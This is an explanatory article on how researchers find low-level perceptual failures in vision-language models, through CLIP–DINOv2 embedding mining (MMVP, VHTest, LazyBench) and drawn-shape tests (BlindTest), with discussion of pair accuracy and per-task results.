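# Low-level perceptual failures of vision-language models found without starting from verbal hypotheses

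## What these failures are, and what it means to search for them without words

Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text as input and reply in text. Some papers call them multimodal large language models. They describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about charts, yet some give wrong answers about things anyone can see in the picture, such as whether two lines cross or which way a dog faces. These errors are low-level perceptual failures, and researchers found many of them without first writing down a guess about what the models would get wrong.

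For example, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, drew two filled circles of equal size, one magenta and one blue, on a blank canvas. They asked each model, in separate Yes-or-No questions, whether the circles were touching and whether they were overlapping. In some images the gap between the circles was as wide as a circle's radius, so the right answer to both questions was No. GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, still answered Yes to some of them. This is one of seven such tasks in the BlindTest suite. Models have improved a great deal since. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, report that the five best models get 96% to 98% of elementary text and image questions right on a single attempt, though visual perception accounts for 73% of the remaining wrong answers.

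### How a picture becomes an answer

The main components of a typical VLM are a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model (*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). LLaVA, an early VLM with a simple design, shows how they fit together.

Software first crops the image to a square and resizes it. It then divides the image into 576 patches, in 24 rows of 24, according to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024). The vision encoder turns these patches into lists of numbers, one list per patch. LLaVA's encoder is a Vision Transformer, a design from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) that handles a picture as a sequence of patches, roughly as a language model handles a sentence as a sequence of words. Inside the encoder, information passes between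 patches, so the numbers for a patch at the edge of one circle can also reflect what lies next to it.

The language model cannot use these lists directly. In the original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), a single trained matrix multiplies each list to produce a new one with as many entries as the language model uses for a word. This matrix is the projection layer, and its outputs are the visual tokens. The language model receives the 576 visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence, then generates its answer one piece at a time.

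*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) still uses this design. It keeps the encoder and the language model fixed and trains only the projector, which is a small neural network instead of a single matrix. Both versions of the projector process each patch separately, so they cannot compare neighbouring patches. Any comparison between the edges of two circles must happen in the encoder or the language model.

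The encoder also processes the image before the question comes in, a design called late fusion. Anh Nguyen, one of the BlindTest researchers, suggested in TechTalks' *Why vision-language models fail on simple visual tests* that a model should ideally take the question into account while it extracts visual features, so that a question about a gap could direct processing to the gap. Early-fusion models such as Meta's Chameleon process image and text together from the start. Late fusion is a plausible cause of the circle errors, but the circle test does not isolate it, because a model could wrongly answer Yes whether the encoder lost the information about the gap or the language model failed to use it.

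### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is the list of numbers that an encoder assigns to an image or a text, and it can be pictured as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. To compute it, we multiply the two embeddings' matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. It is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

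Two photographs might differ only in that the dog faces left in one and right in the other. If an encoder gives them the embeddings (4, 3) and (3, 4) (the numbers are invented), the products of their matching entries add up to 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, and the embeddings hardly distinguish the photographs. A second encoder might give them (4, 3) and (4, −3), also of length 5. The sum is then 16 − 9 = 7 and the similarity is 7/25, or 0.28, so these embeddings keep the photographs well apart. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but the calculation is the same.

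An erroneous agreement occurs when two inputs differ in a way that matters but receive nearly the same embedding. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) uses such agreements to find images that VLMs are likely to get wrong. It looks for CLIP-blind pairs, which are pairs of images that the encoder CLIP embeds as similar and the encoder DINOv2 embeds as different. The two encoders can disagree because they were trained differently.

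### CLIP learns from captions, DINOv2 from images alone

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. CLIP is really two encoders, one for images and one for texts, whose embeddings live in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. That makes over a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the others. Writing s(i, j) for the similarity between image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

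−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all captions j in the batch and τ is a learned number that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. A matching term does the same for each caption across all the images, and the total loss averages the two.

If a batch contains only the two dog photographs, both with the caption "a dog on the lawn", each photograph is equally similar to both captions because the captions are identical. The fraction in the formula is therefore one half and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, whatever the encoder does with the direction of the dog. The term for the captions is lowest, also at log 2, when the two photographs match the caption equally well. If the captions had mentioned the direction, the loss would have rewarded an encoder that separated the photographs. CLIP's training therefore favours the details that people write down,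 but it does not force the encoder to discard the rest. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the rest the encoder keeps.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues at Meta (*DINOv2*, 2023) trained DINOv2 without text because captions "only approximate the rich information in images". They gave two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, different crops of the same image and adjusted the student to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights, so they contain no outside knowledge. They also hid some patches of the image from the student but not from the teacher, and trained the student to reproduce the teacher's output for those patches, which it could do only by using the surrounding picture. The training set had 142 million images.

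This makes DINOv2 a useful comparison for CLIP, though hardly a neutral one. Its image-level objective trains it to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same image, which does little to make it encode where things are in the frame. Its training data also depends partly on words, because Oquab and colleagues chose most of the images for their visual similarity to existing collections, including ImageNet-22k, whose images people had sorted by noun.

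The pair search compares images using the embedding that CLIP matches with captions, which represents the whole image, whereas a VLM such as LLaVA receives embeddings of the separate patches. Two photographs can therefore have almost identical whole-image embeddings but different patch embeddings.

### What counts as a low-level perceptual failure

A low-level perceptual failure is a wrong answer to a question that takes little knowledge or reasoning and concerns a plainly visible property, such as position, crossing, overlap, orientation or count. A wrong answer alone does not show what caused it, so researchers have had to devise ways to distinguish these failures from other kinds.

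Some errors come from gaps in knowledge. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLM that placed a palace complex in Beijing. A follow-up question showed that it had mistaken the building, Mukden Palace in Shenyang, for the Forbidden City. In another example, the model accepted the correct name of an insect, the Pale Tussock Moth, but gave its home as the East Coast of North America, when the species is native to Asia and Europe. Vo and colleagues sort such errors by checking whether the model recognises the thing and, if it does, repeating the question with the name supplied. Neither example is low-level in the sense meant here. Even the palace error, which is a failure of recognition, depends on knowledge of what Mukden Palace looks like, and perceiving two coloured circles requires no comparable knowledge.

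In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) distinguish perception, which identifies what is in a diagram, from reasoning, which derives what follows from it. They took physics and geometry problems that models had failed with the diagram and replaced the diagram with a correct description written by a person. Gemini 2.5 Flash then solved 61% of the physics problems it had missed, which suggests that reading the diagram had been the main obstacle. Llama 4 Maverick solved 7%, so most of its failures probably had other causes. This test would be pointless for the two circles, because a correct description ("there is a gap between them") already contains the answer. As a rule of thumb, a task is low-level if almost nothing is left to derive once someone has stated the visible fact.

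A model may also answer wrongly because the question is unclear. In pilot work for *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that underspecified questions had caused many apparent perception failures. A question might not say whether to count objects that are partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image. They rewrote such questions until independent annotators agreed on what was being asked, and kept an item only if three people all answered it correctly. The question about overlapping circles can be ambiguous too. Two circles that meet at a single point touch but do not overlap, so a model that answers Yes may be using the word "overlapping" differently from the answer key rather than misperceiving the picture. This ambiguity cannot explain a Yes when the gap between the circles is a whole radius.

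Counting ten overlapping rings is a borderline case. The rings are all visible, but counting them takes a little reasoning, because the model must follow each outline through its crossings and keep track of which rings it has counted. Memory of a familiar image can also interfere. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues drew five to nine rings in two rows, like the Olympic logo, and when Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five rings, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time. One sensible check is to separate the rings. If a model can count ten separate rings but not ten linked ones, the overlap causes the error, and the failure is perceptual. Gemini 1.5 Pro had trouble counting more than six shapes regardless of spacing, so its errors are weaker evidence about perception.

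### Where words enter a search

Any search for failures needs someone or something to propose a weakness, supply images, judge the answers, and summarize the separate errors as a pattern. In a language-first audit, a person or a language model first writes down a suspected weakness, such as "confuses left and right", and then makes or finds images to test it. The other methods introduce words later or use fewer of them.

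| Method | Who proposes the weakness | What supplies the image | Who judges the answer | Who sums up the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding mining | Two encoders that disagree (no words) | Existing image collections, through the same disagreement (no words) | People who look at the pair and write a question with its answer (words) | A language model that reads the questions (words) |
| Drawn shapes | Researchers, after errors they have come across (some words) | A drawing program with set sizes and distances (numbers) | A script, against an answer that the geometry fixes (a word or a number) | Researchers, from accuracy at each setting (numbers, then words) |
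| Borrowed human tests | Research on human vision (words about people, not about models) | Pictures that suit the human task (some words) | An answer key (words or a choice of picture) | Researchers who sort the errors (words) |
| Language-first audit | A person or language model that states a suspicion (words) | Images that fit the statement (words) | A person or a model (words) | A person or a model (words) |

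Embedding mining relies least on words at the start of the search, but even this method soon uses them. For *Eyes Wide Shut?*, people looked at the image pairs found using the encoders, decided which difference mattered, and wrote 300 questions for 150 pairs. GPT-4 then sorted the questions and their answer options into nine patterns, such as "Orientation and Direction", from a prompt that contained no images. The patterns therefore describe what people chose to ask about, and they leave out any difference between two images that nobody turned into a question.

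When a VLM test is borrowed from research on humans, the words describing what it tests come from another field. *BabyVision* (2026) tests visual abilities that people develop before they can speak, and has 388 tasks according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. Developmental psychologists had described these abilities in words when studying infants, but had no theory about where a VLM would fail.

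BlindTest is harder to place. Nguyen told TechTalks that the group had been working with maps and directed graphs (diagrams of points joined by arrows), noticed that VLMs did poorly on them, and stripped the images down to the simplest form that still caused trouble. The work therefore began with an observed failure, but people chose to test circles, lines and grids rather than other shapes. The idea of an eye test also guided them, although they did not reuse optometrists' charts, partly because models may have seen those online in training and partly because GPT-4o already read them very well. By the time they wrote the paper, they had also hypothesized that models would struggle with shapes that are close together or overlap. On a strict reading, this is a verbal hypothesis followed by images made to test it, as in a language-first audit.

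The difference lies mostly in the images. An auditor with a list of suspicions could easily have written the question "Are the two circles overlapping?" An exact arrangement of shapes on a white canvas is much harder to put into words, as Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues point out. Their program needed no description because it varied the spacing between the circles directly, from an overlap of a quarter of a diameter to a gap of half a diameter, in steps of a twentieth of a diameter. It repeated every step for four circle sizes and four orientations.

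## Image pairs mined from disagreement between two encoders

Embedding mining starts from existing photographs, whereas a drawing program varies only the quantities that someone thought to build into it. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the underlying idea, erroneous agreement, for pairs of sentences. *Eyes Wide Shut?* applied it to images in January 2024.

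### Why agreement can reveal an error

Suppose an encoder gives the left-facing dog and the right-facing dog the same embedding, and the language model receives no other information about the picture. Its input is then identical for both photographs. Apart from randomness in word choice, it must give the same answer to "Which way is the dog facing?" both times, so at least one answer must be wrong.

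Let f be the encoder, g everything that comes after it, and q the question, so that the answer for image a is g(f(a), q). If f(a) = f(b), then g(f(a), q) = g(f(b), q), whatever g is. A better language model changes only g, so it cannot repair the error. The equality alone is not enough to tell which image is badly encoded. If the shared embedding fits a left-facing dog, the encoder has failed on the other photograph, and if it fits neither direction, the encoder has failed on both.

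Embeddings of different photographs are almost never identical, which weakens the argument. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, two embeddings of equal length are about 18 degrees apart, and the difference between them is about 32% as long as either one, so a later stage could still tell them apart. The patch embeddings that LLaVA receives may differ even more. High similarity is therefore a good reason to suspect a failure, but the VLM still has to be tested on the images.

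High similarity between two different images is not always a fault. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) examined SigLIP and SigLIP2, which learn from images and texts much as CLIP does. In both, many pairs of images from the same class were less similar than some pairs from different classes, so two cats can be further apart than a cat and a dog. The paper treats this as normal and even desirable in a general-purpose encoder. That seems right, since an embedding has to summarise many properties at once. Two photographs may show the same breed of dog on the same lawn in the same light and differ only in which way the dog faces. Their high similarity becomes a fault when a task depends on that direction.

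### The search, step by step

The procedure in *Eyes Wide Shut?* runs as follows.

1. Take large collections of images. The researchers used ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a set of web images chosen for their looks.
2. Compute two embeddings of every image, one with CLIP ViT-L/14 and one with DINOv2 ViT-L/14. Both are large Vision Transformers that use patches of 14 by 14 pixels.
3. Compare the images in pairs, and keep a pair if its cosine similarity is above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2.
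4. Have a person look at the pair and find a visible detail that CLIP seems to have overlooked.
5. Have the person write a simple question about that detail, with two answer options, so that the right answer differs between the images.
6. Ask a VLM the question about each image separately, and give credit only if it answers correctly both times.

The first three steps use no questions and no VLM, which saves computation on large collections. A million images form about 500 billion pairs. A program can compute each image's embedding once and then compare pairs with simple arithmetic, whereas a VLM would have to process a question for every pair.

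CLIP similarity alone would also turn up near-duplicates, such as two copies of a photograph at different sizes. The DINOv2 threshold removes pairs whose DINOv2 embeddings are also similar. The CLIP threshold of 0.95 is less extreme than it sounds. *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023), a study of images generated with Stable Diffusion, found CLIP similarities of 0.70 to 0.90 between text prompts and similarly high values between images. Later studies chose different cut-offs.

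### The MMVP benchmark

The 150 pairs and their 300 questions make up the Multimodal Visual Patterns (MMVP) benchmark. One question is whether a butterfly's wings are closer to being open or closed. Four volunteers saw the questions in random order and answered an average of 95.7% correctly.

The models of late 2023 did far worse. GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available GPT-4 model with vision, got 38.7% of the pairs right. Google's Gemini Pro was the only other model to beat the 25% expected from guessing. LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%, and the original LLaVA scored 6.0%. InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Google's Bard also scored below 25%. All of these models are now several generations old.

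Human accuracy is measured per question and model accuracy per pair, so the two are not directly comparable. The human error rate of 4.3% on 300 questions is about 13 wrong answers. Even if each wrong answer fell in a different pair, people would still get about 91% of pairs right, more than 50 points above GPT-4V.

The researchers also checked whether the question format affected GPT-4V's score. It scored 40.3% when they swapped the order of the two options and 37.3% when they labelled the options (1) and (2) instead of (a) and (b). These changes amount to two or three of the 150 pairs. *Eyes Wide Shut?* takes this as further evidence that the fault lies in the vision encoder. The test does make option order and labels an unlikely cause, but a language model that received good visual information and failed to use it could also score about the same in all three versions.

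### What pair accuracy measures

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs on which a model answers correctly for both images. With two options, independent random guesses are both right 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. A model that always gives the same answer to both images gets exactly one right, so it scores 50% on questions and 0% on pairs. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly, with independent errors, scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% on pairs.

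Errors need not be independent, though. Write Q for the share of questions answered correctly, P for the share of pairs answered correctly, and S for the share of pairs on which the model gives the same answer twice. Each pair in S contributes one right answer out of two, so

Q = P + S/2, or equivalently P = Q − S/2.

The same 60% on questions can therefore go with very different scores on pairs:

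| How the model answers | Questions right (Q) | Same answer to both images (S) | Pairs right (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always gives both images the same answer | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Right on 60% of questions, independent errors | 60% | 48% | 36% |
| Right on 60%, never wrong on both images | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Right on 60%, never right on just one image | 60% | 0% | 60% |

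GPT-4V's 38.7% on MMVP means it answered between 39% and 69% of the questions correctly. If its errors were independent, the figure would be 62%. They probably aren't, because the search selects images that an encoder fails to distinguish, which makes identical answers more likely.

Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues (2024) measured S directly in *MediConfusion*. They ran the same kind of search on about 80,000 radiology images, using a medical version of CLIP, and built 176 pairs of questions. GPT-4o gave the same answer to both images in 75% of the pairs. It got 56.25% of the questions and 18.75% of the pairs right, as the formula requires. Random guessing would get 50% and 25%, so GPT-4o was slightly better than chance on questions but worse on pairs, because its answer depended too little on which image it received. The formula applies here too, although the errors are not low-level ones,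 since the questions require medical knowledge.

CLIP itself is a more extreme case. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested it on paired photographs of one object to the left or right of another. CLIP chose the correct caption for 49.0% of the images, but for both images in only 1.9% of the pairs. By the formula, it chose the same caption for both images about 94% of the time. A model can therefore score far below chance on pairs just because it is insensitive to the difference.

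### Nine patterns and a test for the encoders

GPT-4 named the nine patterns only after the pairs and questions were complete. Its prompt asked what an image embedding model struggled with, which assumed that the model did struggle. The list therefore only groups the questions by topic, and finding out whether encoders do badly on each topic required a separate test.

That test is MMVP-VLM. It has 15 pairs for each pattern, and each image has a short description, such as "a dog facing left", instead of a question. An encoder trained on images and texts can be tested without a language model by checking whether it matches both images in a pair with the right descriptions. *Eyes Wide Shut?* reports results for ten encoders from 2021 to 2023. The table compares OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, at the lower of its two image resolutions, with DFN ViT-H/14, which had the best average and more than twice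 as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| Pattern | Typical subject of a question | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | DFN ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and Direction | Which way a dog or a school bus faces | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Presence of Specific Features | Whether the image contains a certain element | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| State and Condition | Whether a flag is blowing or the ground is wet | 20.0% | 73.3% |
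| Quantity and Count | How many objects there are | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| Positional and Relational Context | Where one thing is relative to another | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Color and Appearance | What colour something is | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| Structural and Physical Characteristics | How an object is built | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Text | Letters or symbols in the image | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Viewpoint and Perspective | Where the camera was | 13.3% | 53.3% |
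| Average | | 19.3% | 39.3% |

*Eyes Wide Shut?* concludes that larger models and more training data help with only two patterns, colour and state. Viewpoint may be a third, since two SigLIP versions also reached 53.3% on it. However, each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes a score by 6.7 points, and the scores are unstable. OpenAI's encoder scored 53.3% on colour at the lower resolution and 20.0% at the higher one. Size is also not the main thing that separates the encoders. The largest, EVA02 with 5 billion parameters, averaged 33.3%, less than the DFN model with a fifth as many. The result for orientation is more secure, because none of the ten encoders scored above 26.7%.

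The comparison between encoders is also biased because, as *un²CLIP* (2025) points out, the pairs are adversarial to the original CLIP model. The search kept images that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 confused, so that model's 19.3% is low partly because of how the pairs were chosen. Some of the 20-point gain would probably have appeared even if the newer encoders were no better overall. A fair comparison would mine pairs against each encoder in turn. The researchers also added questions where a pattern had fewer than 15 pairs, so for those few items the verbal category came first.

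The usual score for such benchmarks may also understate what models can do. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) argues that it does, because it makes isolated comparisons and ignores the best overall matching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first caption has a similarity of 0.30 to its own image and 0.31 to the other, while the second has 0.28 to its own image and 0.20 to the other. The encoder picks the wrong image for the first caption and fails the pair. Choosing the matching with the highest total would give the right result, since the correct matching totals 0.30 + 0.28 = 0.58 and the incorrect one 0.31 + 0.20 = 0.51. But this method also uses the fact that each caption belongs to a different image, which makes the task easier, and it raises the score for guessing to 50%.

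A larger problem for the principle of erroneous agreement is that a VLM built on CLIP may still detect the difference between the images in a CLIP-blind pair. Li and colleagues ran MMVP-VLM on the higher-resolution CLIP ViT-L/14 and on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses the same vision encoder with unchanged weights. CLIP matched 20.7% of the pairs correctly and LLaVA matched 49.6%, so the encoder must have preserved the relevant detail in many images that CLIP could not match. Embedding similarity is still informative, since patterns that were hard for CLIP also tended to be hard for the VLMs in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, and mixing in DINOv2's features improved LLaVA's MMVP score.

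### VHTest and LazyBench

Two other benchmarks from 2024 show how much depends on what researchers do with the pairs. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, used the search as the first step of their tool, VHTest. They took photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and kept pairs whose similarity was at least 0.9 in CLIP and at most 0.55 in DINOv2. From these they selected the 200 pairs with the highest CLIP similarity and wrote 800 questions, 100 for each of eight visual properties.

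GPT-4V answered 74.5% of the questions correctly. It scored 100% on shape, 98% on size, 92% on colour, 60% on counting and 28% on orientation. The quota of 100 questions per property may partly explain why most questions about images from CLIP-blind pairs caused no failure, because a question about shape did not have to concern whatever made the encoders disagree. Orientation was again the weakest property, this time in a different image collection and with open-ended questions, so the weakness is probably not specific to MMVP.

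Huang and colleagues then had GPT-4V describe the kind of image that tends to cause each type of error, and had the image generator DALL-E 3 produce new pictures from the descriptions. On 1,200 questions about the new pictures, GPT-4V's accuracy fell to 38.3%, and on shape it fell from 100% to 48.7%. So in this case a step that used verbal hypotheses exposed failures that the mined photographs had not. But the size of the effect depends on the question format. When the researchers turned the shape questions into yes-or-no questions, GPT-4V got 76% right, where guessing gives 50%.

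To build LazyBench, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No*, searched ImageNet and MMVP for image pairs with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99, and had people rather than DINOv2 judge which pairs looked clearly different. They wrote yes-or-no questions about the differences and kept those that the web version of GPT-4V was likely to get wrong. For each of the resulting 101 images, they added a multiple-choice question, a short-answer question and a description task, all about the same detail. For example, one image shows a motorcycle racer in a sleeveless suit. The yes-or-no question asks whether the suit has long sleeves, and the description task asks what the racer is wearing on the upper body.

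GPT-4o answered 60.4% of the yes-or-no questions correctly but described the detail correctly in 84.2% of the images. When its yes-or-no answer was wrong, its description was right three quarters of the time. GPT-4V improved from 28.7% to 52.5% on the yes-or-no questions when it had to describe the detail first. If a model can describe a detail correctly, the encoder must have passed that information to the language model.

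A tendency to answer Yes would produce much of the pattern that Zhao and colleagues call laziness. The correct answer to every yes-or-no question in LazyBench is No, and they found that the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B tended to answer Yes to all of them. MMVP avoids this problem because a model that always answers Yes gets no credit for any pair.

### The blind spots of the search

Mining finds only differences that the reference encoder registers, and DINOv2 has its own weaknesses. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP encoder and a DINO encoder (the predecessor of DINOv2) from scratch on the same 10 million images, then mined disagreements in both directions. Their DINO was more sensitive than CLIP to colour and style but less sensitive to changes in orientation. On images of single letters and digits, the average similarity between different characters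 was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP. If DINOv2 behaves similarly, the similarity between a photograph of an "A" and one of a "B" would rarely fall below the threshold of 0.6, so mining would usually miss the pair however badly a VLM read it.

This is puzzling because orientation and text are both among the nine patterns. The likely explanation is that natural photographs differ in several ways at once. Two photographs of a dog facing opposite ways may also show different lawns, and DINOv2 may detect that difference. The question writer can then ask which way the dog faces. A pair in which only the direction changes would be a cleaner test, but the search might well discard it.

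Requiring low similarity in DINOv2 generally excludes pairs that differ only subtly. *VidHalluc* (2024) applied the same method to videos, selecting pairs with high similarity in CLIP or SigLIP and low similarity in DINOv2. *No Place to Hide* (2026) objects that such pairs do not look alike enough to test whether a model notices fine details. The same criticism applies to still images. Two drawings of circles, one with a narrow gap and one without, would probably be similar in both encoders, so the search would exclude them as near-duplicates.

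The image collection also limits which failures can be found, because it must contain both a photograph that triggers the failure and a suitable partner for it. ImageNet and COCO, for example, are unlikely to contain circles a few pixels apart. Huang and colleagues add that models may have trained on these public collections, which could inflate their scores. But the medical VLMs that Sepehri and colleagues tested all scored below chance on pairs, even though their training data included the radiology images and their captions.

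The two photographs in a pair may differ in pose, background and lighting, so the person inspecting them may also notice a different detail from the one CLIP failed to encode. Replacing the person with a language model makes the search more dependent on words. In *Unveiling Glitches*, Ranjan, Wen and Bhat (2024) compared the ten nearest neighbours of each image in CLIP and DINOv2, then gave GPT-3.5 the images' captions and asked it to name CLIP's faults. Their final list has 14 faults, including confusion about direction and position, but the GPT-3.5 step could not add a difference that no caption mentioned.

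*Learning to Group and Order* (Yang, Yu and Wei, 2026) trains a VLM on CLIP-blind pairs. It ranks pairs by CLIP similarity minus a weighted DINO similarity, cuts both images in a pair into patches and shuffles the patches together. The VLM must sort the patches by image and restore their order. The correct answer is known from how the images were cut, so nobody has to describe how they differ. *KODA* (2026) compares CLIP and DINOv2 across a whole dataset instead of selected pairs. On photographs of dogs, the mismatches were concentrated in the relationships between particular breeds. Both methods require less human inspection, but neither produces a list of questions that a VLM gets wrong.

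These scores don't estimate how often VLMs fail on ordinary images, because the search selects a tiny fraction of possible pairs that are likely to cause trouble, and people then choose what to ask about them. GPT-4V's scores show how much such choices matter. It answered 74.5% of the first VHTest questions correctly, at most 69% of the MMVP questions, and 28.7% of the yes-or-no questions in LazyBench, where the researchers had used GPT-4V's own errors as a filter. Estimating how common the failures are would require images drawn at random from the kind people give to VLMs, with questions chosen before anyone knew which ones the models would miss.

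## Controlled tests with drawn lines, circles, letters and grids

Two drawings can differ in a single quantity, such as the gap between two circles, unlike the photographs in a mined pair. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues built BlindTest from such drawings, released it in July 2024 and later revised it. Their four main models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all 2024 models that are now several generations old. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current models, but the pattern of errors helps explain why these models failed.

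### The seven tasks

The researchers asked two similar questions about each image and averaged the results. The table lists circles and pentagons separately, although they belong to one task.

| Task | Images | Guessing | Mean of four models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 1,800 | 33.33% | 56.84% | 75.36% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 768 | 50.00% | 86.70% | 93.62% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
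| Name the circled letter in a string | 1,248 | 5.77% | 79.36% | 87.88% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Count overlapping circles | 240 | 20.00% | 39.44% | 66.46% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 240 | 20.00% | 30.99% | 77.71% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Count nested squares | 120 | 25.00% | 74.99% | 92.08% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 264 | 4.55% | 47.35% | 74.26% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
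| Count the coloured paths between two stations | 180 | 33.33% | 48.90% | 58.19% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Average | | 24.00% | 58.07% | 77.84% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

The average covers all eight rows, so counting overlapping shapes has twice the weight of any other task. The paper compares the models with a human accuracy of 100%, which the researchers expected but did not measure.

In the first task, a red line and a blue line cross the canvas from left to right, each with one bend in the middle. The program picks the heights of the end points and bends at random from a 12-by-12 grid. It makes 600 images for each number of intersections (zero, one and two), in two line widths and three canvas sizes. Some models did better when the lines were further apart. According to the conference version by Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 38% of the time when the lines were one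 to two grid cells apart on average, and always right at nine to ten cells. GPT-4o scored 32% at the shortest distances and 29% at the longest, so closeness cannot explain all of its errors.

For the letter task, the program writes a string and draws a red oval around one letter at a time. The strings are "Acknowledgement", "Subdermatoglyphic" and a random sequence of 20 letters. The oval comes in three thicknesses and the text in two fonts, which gives 312 images. The larger count in the table also includes four amounts of padding around the text. The models could spell out the whole string with the oval in place, but they often named a letter next to the circled one. Sometimes they read the oval as part of the letter. Gemini 1.5 Pro read a circled "a" as "@", and GPT-4o often answered "o".

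The overlapping circles and pentagons are arranged like the Olympic rings and vary in size, colour and line width. There are two to five nested squares. Each lies wholly inside the previous one and has sides 75% as long, so their edges never cross.

The grids have three to ten rows and columns, and a model must count both correctly. Half the grids are empty, and the other half have an English word in every cell. Wrong answers were often off by only one or two.

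In the last task, models count the paths between two stations on a drawing that resembles a subway map. Four stations stand at the midpoints of the canvas edges, and one, two or three paths leave each of them. Every path has its own colour and follows an invisible 18-by-18 grid. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted correctly 93.33% of the time when one path left each station, 58.33% with two paths and 22.91% with three.

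### What happens at a gap of 4.8 pixels

The two-circle task has the simplest design. The program uses four circle sizes, 16 distances, four orientations and three canvas sizes, and 4 × 16 × 4 × 3 = 768 images. (The paper's figure of 224 images per canvas size is a slip for 256.)

On the smallest canvas, 384 pixels wide, the largest circles are 96 pixels across. The narrowest gap is 0.05 diameters, or 4.8 pixels, so an encoder with 14-pixel patches has to represent a gap about a third as wide as one patch.

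An image encoder can preserve a gap this narrow. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels holds 588 colour values, three for each pixel. The encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, one of the open models that Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also tested, describes each patch with 1,152 numbers, which is ample room for the detail. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the encoder outputs of two small open models, and these classifiers solved the two-circle task more than 99% of the time.

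The complete models were much less accurate. The conference version gives their accuracy at each distance, averaged over both questions and all sizes and orientations:

| Distance between the circles' edges | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of 0.25 diameters | 98% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Overlap of 0.05 | 97% | 92% | 95% | 64% |
| Exactly touching | 48% | 70% | 64% | 83% |
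| Gap of 0.05 | 18% | 70% | 32% | 82% |
| Gap of 0.10 | 34% | 89% | 53% | 95% |
| Gap of 0.15 | 51% | 94% | 73% | 100% |
| Gap of 0.25 | 67% | 98% | 93% | 100% |
| Gap of 0.50 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At the narrowest gap, GPT-4o was right only 18% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have answered Yes to most of these questions. It reached 50% only at a gap of about 0.15 diameters, as though it treated circles that were merely close as touching. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to make the opposite error and missed 36% of the slightest overlaps. These opposite tendencies are not visible in the overall scores, which were 75.91% for GPT-4o and 90.82% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

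The same design can also test other possible causes. Larger canvases made little difference. Orientation mattered more. On the smallest canvas, Claude 3 Sonnet got 96% right when one circle was above the other and 76% when they were side by side. Colour mattered for GPT-4o, although the paper treats it as unimportant. The model's accuracy rose from 76% with the usual magenta and blue to 87% with red and black, which removed almost half of its errors.

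### Moving the shapes apart

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues considered whether the low scores came from poor prompts, unfamiliar questions (counting to ten, for example), or shapes that were too close together. They tested the third explanation by asking the same questions about shapes spaced farther apart.

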